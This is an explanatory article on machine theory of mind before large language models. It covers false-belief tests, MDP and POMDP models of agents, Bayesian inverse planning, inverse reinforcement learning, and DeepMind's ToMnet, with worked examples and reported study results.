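# Machine theory of mind before large language models

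## Theory of mind and how an agent is described mathematically

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states. A driver uses it when he brakes because he thinks a pedestrian at the kerb has not noticed the car. Machine theory of mind is the attempt to give computers this ability. Well before anyone tried psychologists' theory-of-mind tests on large language models, researchers had found three quite different ways to build machines that reason about other agents. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an ape, a robot, or a dot on a screen that seems to be heading somewhere.

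The term "theory of mind" comes from work on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether a chimpanzee imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because inferring them lets one predict what others will do. Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with ten years of experience with laboratory tasks. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach some bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling in one tape and lay outside the bars in the other three, with nothing in the way, a box in the way, or a box full of cement blocks in the way. The trainer froze each tape at the end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her hints. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes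 came on the cement-block problem.

Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had understood what the actor wanted and assumed he knew how to get it, but accepted that this experiment could not prove it. They could rule out that she was simply matching objects in the photographs to objects in the tapes, since every object appeared in every tape. But she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. Or she might have picked what she would do in the cage herself, which on their account requires some idea of the actor's purpose but no idea of what he knows.

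### The false-belief test

*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces a deeper problem to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper. As long as a person's belief is true, an observer with no idea of beliefs can predict what that person will do as well as an observer who has it. For example, an observer who knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees someone looking for food can predict that the person will walk to the basket simply because the chocolate is there. Predictions based on the person's belief and on the state of the world differ only when the person is wrong. *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (Bennett, 1978) suggested testing such a case by letting the chimpanzee see the key turned, or the box sneaked away, while the human is not looking, and finding out what she then expects him to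 do.

A false-belief test, accordingly, is a test of whether an observer expects an agent to act on a belief that the observer knows to be wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised one for children in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into what is now the standard version, the Sally-Anne test:

1. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves.
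2. While she is away, Anne takes the chocolate out and puts it in a box.
3. Sally comes back.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the chocolate.

The right answer is the basket. Four-year-olds tend to give it, and younger children tend to choose the box, where the chocolate really is.

Bloom and German think that psychologists have read too much into the younger children's failure. A child has to follow two characters, remember two hiding places and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail when an experimenter photographs a scene, rearranges it and asks what the photograph shows, though that question isn't about anyone's beliefs. Even two-year-olds keep some track of what others know. When they want a parent to fetch a toy from a high shelf, they name it and gesture towards it more often if the parent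 was absent when it was put there. Failing the test therefore shows rather little, but Bloom and German argue that passing it does show something, and that a chimpanzee that passed would be "big news". Call and Tomasello (2008), reviewing thirty years of experiments, found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none that they understand false beliefs. Whether they do is still in doubt.

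Passing the false-belief task may show less than Bloom and German allow, though. Some infants appear to pass versions that measure only where they look, and *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* lists several simpler explanations that theorists have offered. One is that infants follow a rule of behaviour, "people go to where they last saw something". Infants could use this rule to predict that Sally will go to the basket without having a concept of belief, and machines can learn such rules too.

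### Expecting agents to be sensible

To predict what Sally will do from her beliefs and desires, one has to assume that she will act sensibly on them. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, built this assumption into the intentional stance, which he compared with two other ways of predicting things. From the physical stance, one uses physics, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one assumes that a thing will work as its maker intended, so one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. By default, one assumes that the agent has every true belief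 that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. A false belief has to be explained by a special history. Sally has one because she put the chocolate in and did not see it taken out.

Dennett went further and made the contested claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. He applied the strategy to chess computers and, more modestly, to thermostats. He admitted that his argument had won few converts. The natural opposing view is that a belief, like a virus, is something inside its host, and outward behaviour is only evidence for it.

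From a very early age, infants seem to expect sensible behaviour. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed babies an animation in which a small circle jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle, repeating it until they lost interest. Once the rectangle was gone, the babies looked longer at the familiar jump than at a new, straight path, which suggests that they found the now pointless jump more surprising. Nine-month-olds responded in the same way.

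Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argued that the babies need not attribute a desire or a belief to the circle. On their account, an infant needs only to relate an action, an end state and the physical obstacles, using a principle of rational action: the action should be the best available way to the goal, given the real situation as the infant understands it. This method fails when the agent has a false belief, because walking to an empty basket is no way to reach a chocolate in a box. To keep regarding Sally as rational, the child has to imagine a world in which the chocolate never moved and attribute that picture to her. Csibra and Gergely compared this step with the invention of imaginary numbers, which mathematicians introduced so that every real number would have a square root.

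A simpler explanation of the circle experiment was that babies merely expect things to travel in straight lines. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested this by making every path curved. Twenty six-month-olds watched a ball leap over barriers, always about as high as it needed to, and then face a very low one. They looked for 16.2 seconds on average when it made a needlessly high leap and 11.4 seconds when it made a low one, even though the high leap was the familiar one. In another experiment, infants expected efficiency even of an agent that had earlier leapt with no barrier in its way. These results are good evidence against the straight-line explanation, but they rely on looking times, and psychologists still argue about what longer looking measures, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations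 in the human adult brain*.

### An agent in a five-square maze

The mathematics of agents starts from the same idea of efficiency. A maze of five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is small enough to work out by hand. The basket is on square 1, the box is on square 5, and Sally stands on square 3. She wants the chocolate, which is currently in the box in plain view.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent choosing actions step by step in a world that it sees completely. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, however the agent got there. An MDP consists of:

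- states *s*, here Sally's square together with the place of the chocolate;
- actions *a*, here a step left, a step right, or staying put;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* (in this maze every step succeeds, so the chance is always 1 or 0);
- costs c(s, a), here 1 for every action until Sally reaches the chocolate, and nothing after that.

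Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, described larger mazes in this way, with a penalty of √2 for each diagonal step. They too penalized standing still, to capture an agent's wish to keep making progress. Their MDP formalizes the scheme that Csibra and Gergely had proposed for infants. It represents the agent's goal and surroundings, but not beliefs that might differ from the facts.

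A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. To find a good policy one computes the value of every action, which is minus the total cost that Sally can expect if she takes that action now and the best route afterwards:

Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of the best action from s′, or zero once Sally has the chocolate. From square 3, stepping right has a value of −2 because it leaves her one step from the chocolate. Staying put wastes a move, so its value is −3. Stepping left has a value of −4 because it leaves her three steps away. A perfectly rational Sally always steps right because that action has the highest value.

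Real agents are less tidy, and so modellers usually assume softmax choice, in which the agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value):

π(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here exp is the exponential function, and the sum over all available actions *a′* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) sets how reliably rational the agent is. For Sally on square 3 it works out like this:

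| β | step right | stay | step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

When β is zero, the agent moves at random, and as β grows, she approaches perfect rationality. The choice of β also affects how well the model explains an observed path. As Baker and colleagues point out, a high β fits direct routes very well but detours very badly, while a low β fits nearly every path, but only loosely.

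Now suppose the corridor turns a corner at each end, so that walls hide squares 1 and 5 from Sally until she is right beside them. She left the chocolate in the basket, and Anne has since moved it to the box. An MDP mispredicts Sally's behaviour because it assumes she knows the true state. With β at 1, it still gives only a 9% chance that she steps left, towards the basket. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) state in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* that MDPs cannot represent beliefs that differ from the true state of the world.

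A partially observable MDP (POMDP) extends the MDP to an agent that sees only part of the world and so must hold beliefs about the rest. It adds observations, with a probability for each observation in each state, and replaces the known state with a belief, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. Suppose Sally gives the basket a probability of 0.9 and the box 0.1, because someone may have moved the chocolate. If she goes left first, she expects to need 2 turns with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 she reaches square 2, sees an empty basket and has to walk to the other end, which takes 4 turns in all, so the average is 2.2. Going right first takes 3.8 turns on average, and waiting a turn before going left takes 3.2. Softmax choice with β at 1 now gives a 64% chance of a step left. The chocolate is in the box in both calculations, so the results differ only because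 Sally's information does.

### Reasoning backwards with Bayes' rule

Sally has to revise her belief when she sees the empty basket, and an observer who watches her has to work back from her movements to what she wants or thinks. Bayes' rule covers both. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. In symbols, for a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*:

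P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the prior, P(e | h) is the likelihood and P(h | e) is the posterior. Dividing by P(e), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1. When Sally is on square 2 and sees an empty basket, the likelihood of that evidence is zero under the hypothesis that the chocolate is in the basket, so her whole belief shifts to the box.

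The observer infers what Sally wants from how she moves. In the open corridor, the chocolate is still in the box, but there is now an apple in the basket, and the observer initially thinks Sally is equally likely to want either. She steps right. With β at 1, that step has a probability of 0.665 if she wants the chocolate and 0.090 if she wants the apple, so the posterior for the chocolate is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.090), or about 0.88. With β at 2 it would be 0.98, because each step by a more reliable agent is stronger evidence of what she wants.

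This calculation assumed that Sally's beliefs were known. Bennett had warned in 1978 that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions only if we assume something about its desires, and vice versa. Once the walls are back, Sally might step left because she thinks the chocolate is in the basket, or because she knows it isn't and would rather have the apple. An observer has to infer belief and desire together, or assume one to infer the other.

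### Three approaches and what divides them

Baker and colleagues gave the machine a model of a rational agent, much like the one above, and used Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goals, and in later work its beliefs, from its actions. ToMnet, a neural network that DeepMind presented in 2018, starts without such a model and learns to predict what unfamiliar agents will do from samples of their past behaviour. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared world, build programs that model other agents in order to cooperate or compete with them.

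These approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether a designer must build in knowledge of how agents work or a machine can learn it. The infant experiments leave this open, because even six-month-olds have had months to learn from watching people.

Predicting behaviour correctly does not seem to amount to attributing mental states. An observer can correctly predict where Sally will look by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any mental state to her. Someone who applied Dennett's standard to the observer might disagree, at least if the predictions held up across many different cases.

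An agent may not always need to model others explicitly to act well with them. Drivers who keep to their own side of the road pass one another without thinking about what the others believe. It is unclear whether such habits are enough at a junction where the traffic lights have failed.

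## Inferring minds by inverting a model of rational planning

The observer in the corridor worked out what Sally probably wanted from a single step. In 2009, Baker and colleagues inferred goals from whole paths through a maze and compared the results with the judgements of people who had watched those paths. Their method, which they called inverse planning, reverses the process of planning by working back from actions to a goal. They compared it with vision, in which the brain recovers a scene from an image. In both cases many causes could have produced the same evidence, so the answer depends partly on what the observer assumes beforehand.

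The calculation is Bayes' rule with goals as the hypotheses:

P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the likelihood, which comes from an MDP with softmax choice, and the second is the prior.

### What counts as a goal

The equation leaves open what kinds of goals agents have. Baker and colleagues tried three priors and a simpler rule:

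- Fixed goal (M1): the agent heads for one place until it gets there. Any detour has to be noise.
- Changing goal (M2): after each action, the agent may switch to another goal with probability γ (gamma).
- Subgoal (M3): the agent may want to pass through some other place on the way.
- Last movement (H): the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved towards. This is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1, so that earlier steps carry no information.

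Suppose, using invented step counts, that a wall with a gap in it stands between an agent and two goals, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. Going around the wall is as short as going through the gap if the agent wants A, but takes 3 extra steps if it wants B. The agent goes around. With β at 1, an agent that wants A does this with probability 0.5, and one that wants B does it with probability exp(−3) / (1 + exp(−3)), or 0.047. The posterior for A is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.047), or 0.91. Lowering β to 0.5 makes the agent more erratic, so one that wants B would go around 18% of the time, and the posterior for A falls to 0.73.

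Past the wall, the agent can turn towards A or B, and the wrong turn makes its route 3 steps longer. With β at 1, it turns towards B with probability 0.953 if it wants B and 0.047 if it wants A. If it turns towards B and goals are fixed, the probability that it wants B rises from 0.09 to only 0.66, because the earlier detour is still evidence against B. If instead there was a 0.25 chance that the agent chose its goal again at random between the two steps, with A and B equally likely, the probability of B is already 0.19 before the turn and rises to 0.82 after it. The table also shows what happens if the agent takes a step that is equally good for both goals.

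| Probability that the goal is B | after going around | then a neutral step | or a step towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Changing goal | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Last movement | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

### Goals in mazes

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with mazes of this kind. In the first, 16 people watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move across a grid with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by one alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. A model predicts the route by averaging each route's probability under the different goals, weighted by the goals' posterior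 probabilities.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, on cases the researchers did not use to fit the model. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
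| Subgoal (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-movement rule did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most of the aliens walked towards something. It failed on neutral steps like the one in the example. After seeing the alien go around the wall, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule rated them about equally likely. When the alien then turned towards B, people quickly changed their minds, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

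No single prior performed best in all three experiments. The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly at judging earlier goals because they give the same answer for every point on the path. On new routes, the fixed-goal model always predicted the shortest path, and the changing-goal model treated a regular detour as a series of arbitrary goal changes. People inferred a subgoal when paths from several starting places all detoured through the same square, and only the subgoal model could make that inference.

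In each of Baker and colleagues' experiments, the prior that best matched people's judgments also made the aliens' paths most probable, so an ideal learner could have picked it from the paths alone. This is their answer to the possible objection that, with enough priors to choose from, one will always fit. The answer is reasonable, though they compared only priors they had already written down.

### Beliefs and the missing food truck

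In these mazes the agent sees everything, an assumption Baker and colleagues dropped in 2017. In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck in the nearer of two parking spots, but a building hides the other spot, which might hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was behind the building. A model whose possible goals are limited to the trucks in the scene cannot reach this conclusion, because the Mexican truck isn't one of them.

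Their model, Bayesian theory of mind (BToM), infers beliefs, desires and percepts together. It treats the student as a POMDP agent. For a single action, the calculation is:

P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

Here S is the situation, O is what the student sees, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, D is his desires and A is his action. The last term is the prior. The other three, from right to left, are:

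- perception: he sees whatever is in his line of sight;
- belief update: he combines what he sees with what he believed before, using Bayes' rule;
- planning: he weighs how much he would enjoy each truck against a small cost for every step, with softmax choice.

The model updates the walker's beliefs at every step of a longer path. Walking past the Korean truck takes effort, so he must expect something better behind the building. Once he has seen the Lebanese truck there, turning back to the Korean truck means he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. He must therefore have been hoping for the Mexican truck.

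In the first experiment, people watched scenarios like this one and rated how much the agent liked each truck and what he had initially thought was in the far spot. The analysis covered 16 participants and 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw only the agent's path and judged where three food carts stood. They knew that the agent preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. On one path, he can see the north spot from the start, walks until he can see the west spot, and then returns to eat at the north one. People overwhelmingly put the Burmese cart in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. He had left the north cart to look for something better and came back without checking the east, so he must have found his favourite closed.

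Baker and colleagues compared BToM with two versions that each lacked one part, and with a heuristic that used only cues from the agent's motion:

| Correlation with people | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost of movement | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

As expected, the version without false beliefs could not predict people's belief ratings at all. More interestingly, the version without a penalty for movement also failed to predict them. Without that penalty, a detour needs no reason, so it is little evidence of what the agent expected to find. Removing false beliefs also worsened the predictions of desires, as one would expect if people infer beliefs and desires together.

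The heuristic's correlation with people's belief ratings is 0.77, almost the same as BToM's, even though the heuristic does not represent mental states. It is a weighted sum of cues, such as movement towards each possible goal, with ten weights fitted to people's ratings. Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic is poorly calibrated despite this correlation, because its predictions cover too narrow a range and most of them fall into two clusters with little variation inside either. This is a real defect, but it also means that a rough two-way sort is enough to score 0.77, so the belief ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason about mental states.

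The better evidence is that BToM predicted both kinds of rating with the same value of β, while the heuristic was the worst at predicting desire ratings. The heuristic also did much worse than BToM on the hidden carts, even with 48 fitted weights. Its score there is imprecise (95% interval 0.10 to 0.83), but BToM's interval is entirely higher (0.86 to 0.94).

BToM's correlation of 0.91 with people's desire ratings also calls for some caution. The scenarios fell into seven basic types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, people's desire ratings hardly varied, and BToM's finer predictions had no detectable relation to them. Within-type predictions about beliefs were modestly related to people's ratings.

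### If people are not rational

Baker and colleagues defend modeling people as rational planners, even though psychologists have documented many ways in which people choose badly. They argue that BToM describes what observers assume about others, and that observers may expect people to be more rational than they are. They cite people's surprise at demonstrations of human irrationality as evidence for this. They also suspect that people do plan well when the task is as simple and ancient as walking to food.

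The reply seems right as a defence of a theory about human observers, although their experiment offers little evidence on how observers handle irrational behaviour. They excluded 5 of the original 78 scenarios from the analysis because the agent's behaviour in them was not consistent with rationality. The reply is much less help to someone who wants a machine to find out what a person really wants, because the correlations measure agreement with human observers, and a machine that agrees with them perfectly will also share their mistakes.

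### Separating preferences from irrationality

Inverse reinforcement learning, a close relative of inverse planning, aims to find out what a person really wants. It infers a reward function, which scores how good each action in each state is for the person, so that a machine can pursue the same ends or advise on them. Many methods assume softmax choice, which works well as long as people's mistakes are random but goes wrong when they repeat the same mistake. If a man who wants to stop smoking lights a cigarette every evening, each cigarette counts as further evidence that he wants to smoke.

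Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot learn a model of human error from behaviour alone. They described a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly, and so knows what the person would do in every state, cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into π.

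The student at the food trucks, for example, may love Mexican food and plan well. Or he may hate it and always do the opposite of what would suit him. Or he may want nothing and simply walk that way. No observation can distinguish the first two explanations, because in softmax choice, reversing the signs of both β and every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The perverse student's program is hardly longer than the sensible student's, since it only adds two minus signs. The student who wants nothing has one of the shortest programs, because it only lists what he does. A realistic description must also specify which of the student's choices are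 mistakes and how bad they are, so it is probably longer. They argue for this last point but do not prove it, and the whole result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined exactly.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot provide them. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. This goes further than Bennett's warning that one can infer beliefs only by assuming something about desires. Inverse planning avoids the problem because its designers supply the assumptions that β is positive, that walking is a cost, and that the agent wants one of a few listed things. These assumptions are sensible, but watching the agent for longer would not confirm them. The problem disappears if the machine only has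 to predict what people will do, since all three students behave identically.

### Who writes the list of hypotheses?

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote down the possible goals, beliefs and actions in advance, which nobody does for an observer in ordinary life. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that finding the best plan in a POMDP is computationally intractable in general, and they used approximate methods even for their small scenes. They stress that BToM describes which inferences people make, and that people may reach them with less computation, such as by inferring desires first and then beliefs.

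Some recent systems get the hypotheses from a language model. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used one to propose what an agent might prefer and estimate how likely each action would be under each proposal. They then used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each proposal. In one test, an agent walked towards a Japanese restaurant, found it closed and went back to a Chinese one, ignoring a Mexican one that was open. Out of 20 hypotheses, the combined system with OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the correct order of preference a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o was asked directly.

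Gelpí and colleagues also used MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people looking for things in a flat. On the questions about goals, their system with GPT-4 scored 67.5%, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for humans. The score rose from 2.7% to 80.4% when the person's belief had been updated, but only from 42.7% to 46.6% when the person had a false belief. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger language model to supply the action probabilities, steered by a small one trained on such scenes. With both video and text, this system scored 81.3% on the whole test, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier system and 93.0% for humans. The language models in these comparisons are now old, so the scores do not show how much a current one would gain from inverse planning.

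Listing the actions that an agent could have taken is just as hard. Biting from the same burrito suggests that two people are close, but less so if they had no knife to cut it. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave a language model short stories like this. It listed what else the pair could have done and scored each option for how far it satisfied their desire, how much effort it took and how much it exposed them to each other. A fixed inverse-planning model then treated the pair as a single planner, penalised less for exposure the closer they are, and inferred what they wanted, how hard the alternatives were or how close the pair were. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, its inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.991 for food stories in which the relationship was known, 0.987 for food stories in which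 people had to infer it, and 0.988 for stories about other things, such as sharing a bed or a secret. These figures are averages over many stories, so they are higher than correlations for single scenarios would be.

These systems make inverse planning usable in situations nobody has coded by hand, but they also change what its success means. The 2009 and 2017 models calculated the probability that someone with a given goal would act in a given way from a theory of rational planning that the researchers had written. In the systems of Gelpí and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, a language model trained on data supplies that probability. Much of these systems' knowledge about agents is therefore learned, although a designer still supplies the Bayesian reasoning around it.

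## Learning to predict agents from their behaviour

ToMnet, DeepMind's neural network, has to learn both how agents tend to behave and how to draw conclusions about a new one. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) argued that writing models of agents by hand becomes intractable as the agents and their tasks grow more complex. A designer can describe how a hungry student plans a walk to lunch, but a program that has learned by trial and error may have habits its makers don't know about. Inverse planning also takes a lot of computation for each new agent, whereas a trained network makes predictions quickly. People understand one another without knowing about each other's neurons, so a useful model of an agent need not resemble its inner workings.

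ToMnet is trained by meta-learning, which means training on many small learning problems so that the learner can solve a new one from little data. Each problem is to predict the behaviour of an unfamiliar agent. ToMnet takes some of the agent's past behaviour as input and predicts what the agent will do next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions.

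### From past episodes to a prediction

The agents live in gridworlds, small mazes of squares with walls and coloured objects, and an episode is one run through a maze. ToMnet sees the whole maze and every action, but not the agent's rewards or policy. The data pass through three connected networks:

1. The character net turns each past episode into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds the lists together: e_char = Σ f(past episode).
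2. The mental-state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with its character: e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char).
3. The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze. It outputs the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will take each object, and the squares it is likely to visit, with earlier visits counting for more.

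The weights stay fixed after training. They capture what the training agents had in common, and the predictions depend on them alone when there are no past episodes, so they act as a prior. The embedding differs for each agent and, like a posterior, shifts the predictions towards that agent's particular behaviour.

The first experiment compared ToMnet with the exact Bayesian answer. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, whatever its surroundings. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with a parameter α that controls how varied an agent's behaviour is. If an agent has taken some action n times in N observations, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will take it next as

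(n + α) / (N + 5α)

Before any observations, the probability that an agent steps left is 0.2. Suppose it then steps left once. If α is 0.01, nearly every agent repeats a single action, so the probability of another step left rises to 1.01/1.05, or 0.96. If α is 3, agents mix their actions and the probability rises only to 4/16, or 0.25. ToMnet learned to approximate these probabilities after training on 1,000 agents from one population. After training on a mixture of two populations, it also took into account which population a new agent probably came from. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not find this surprising, since earlier work had shown that networks can learn such inferences. But the result means that a machine can learn the Bayesian reasoning that Baker and colleagues programmed by hand, at least where that reasoning amounts to counting.

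### Agents with goals

The next agents planned perfectly and preferred one of four objects. After seeing one past episode, ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that broadly matched what the agent did. The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for every step, so these agents usually took the nearest object. If an agent had gone a long way for an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in the maze. When an agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something close. BToM weighs desire against effort in the same way, but the researchers had not built into ToMnet the assumption that walking takes effort.

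The next agents were themselves neural networks, trained by trial and error to reach a marked square (the subgoal) and then their favourite object. One kind was blind, one saw the 5 × 5 squares around it but had no memory, and one had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ten agents for each combination of kind and favourite object, with four possible objects, making 120 in all, and trained another 120 for testing. ToMnet distinguished the three kinds from past behaviour alone. It predicted that blind agents would carry on until they hit a wall and then turn, that sighted agents without memory would take objects as they came across them, and that those with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

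The most interesting result came when the researchers limited how much information the character embedding could hold. The sighted agents without memory fell into two clusters, one that followed the walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise. The researchers had not known about this difference, and an inverse planner could not have found it, because it can only choose among hypotheses that somebody has supplied. People still had to interpret the clusters, but this is the best evidence for learning models of agents instead of writing them by hand.

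### A Sally-Anne test in a gridworld

For their version of the Sally-Anne test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used sighted agents with memory, 40 for training and 40 for testing. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would instantly change places. An agent that had seen its favourite blue object before walking away to the subgoal noticed the change only if the object's old place was within two squares, and then it no longer turned back towards that place. If the old place was farther away, the agent's next move was the same as if the objects had not moved.

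ToMnet was shown every swap, but it still predicted that an agent would head back to the old place if the swap had happened out of the agent's sight. It also correctly predicted that such agents would change course later. The match wasn't perfect, because the agents responded only to swaps within their view, while ToMnet predicted some response to swaps beyond it as well. When the training agents had different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from past behaviour how far each one could see. The researchers were most surprised that the results looked much the same when ToMnet's training had included no swaps.

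The researchers also trained agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. ToMnet predicted that a visible swap would change the report and that a hidden one would not, though the boundary between the two cases was again blurred. The reports did not affect the agents' actions, so predicting them was a separate task, which ToMnet could learn only because the researchers supplied the agents' actual reports during training.

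### Beliefs or distances?

Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that ToMnet implicitly understood that agents act on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. But ToMnet may have learned only that distant changes rarely alter an agent's next move. Neither this rule nor the rule that people go to where they last saw something requires a concept of belief.

The blurred boundary fits a distance rule slightly better, although an observer that attributes beliefs might also be unsure how far an agent can see. The result without swaps shows that ToMnet had not memorised how agents react to swaps. It does not exclude the distance rule, since nearby things probably also influence an agent's next move most in mazes without swaps. The distance rule has more trouble explaining the agents with different fields of view, because it needs a different range for each one. Even so, what an agent can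 see in these mazes depends only on distance. Separating the two explanations would require an agent that stands beside the swap with its eyes shut, or a distant agent that is told about the swap.

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the same difficulty affects much of the field. Training optimises a network only for its score, so if a simpler rule scores as well as reasoning about minds, the network may learn that rule instead. They call such rules shortcuts. Their main example is an experiment that three of them helped run, in which a subordinate agent learned to leave food alone when a dominant one could see it. The subordinate could get this right using only the dominant agent's position and orientation relative to the food, even though the behaviour looks like perspective-taking. They suggest that positions and distances could provide a similar shortcut in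 ToMnet's false-belief test.

Aru and colleagues argue that a good score cannot prove a network did without shortcuts. This objection is hard to answer, though they do not claim that any of these networks used one. They doubt that more complicated tasks alone would help, because those contain regularities too. Instead they recommend finding the part of a network that seems to encode what another agent sees or believes, removing it, and checking whether the network can still do the task. Few researchers had looked inside their networks at the time. They also point out that people use shortcuts to understand one another, especially when busy with something else, so using some does not in itself make a machine unlike us.

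ToMnet has other limits that its designers acknowledged. They tested it only in gridworlds that it could observe in full, whereas people often have to work out what someone else knows that they don't. Real agents also rarely supply a complete record of their beliefs to learn from. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a calculation by Julian Jara-Ettinger, one of the researchers behind BToM, that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant learning that way would need 175,000 labelled examples a day. The amount of data is a good reason to doubt that infants learn as ToMnet does, but it matters less to an engineer who can generate millions of episodes.

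### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

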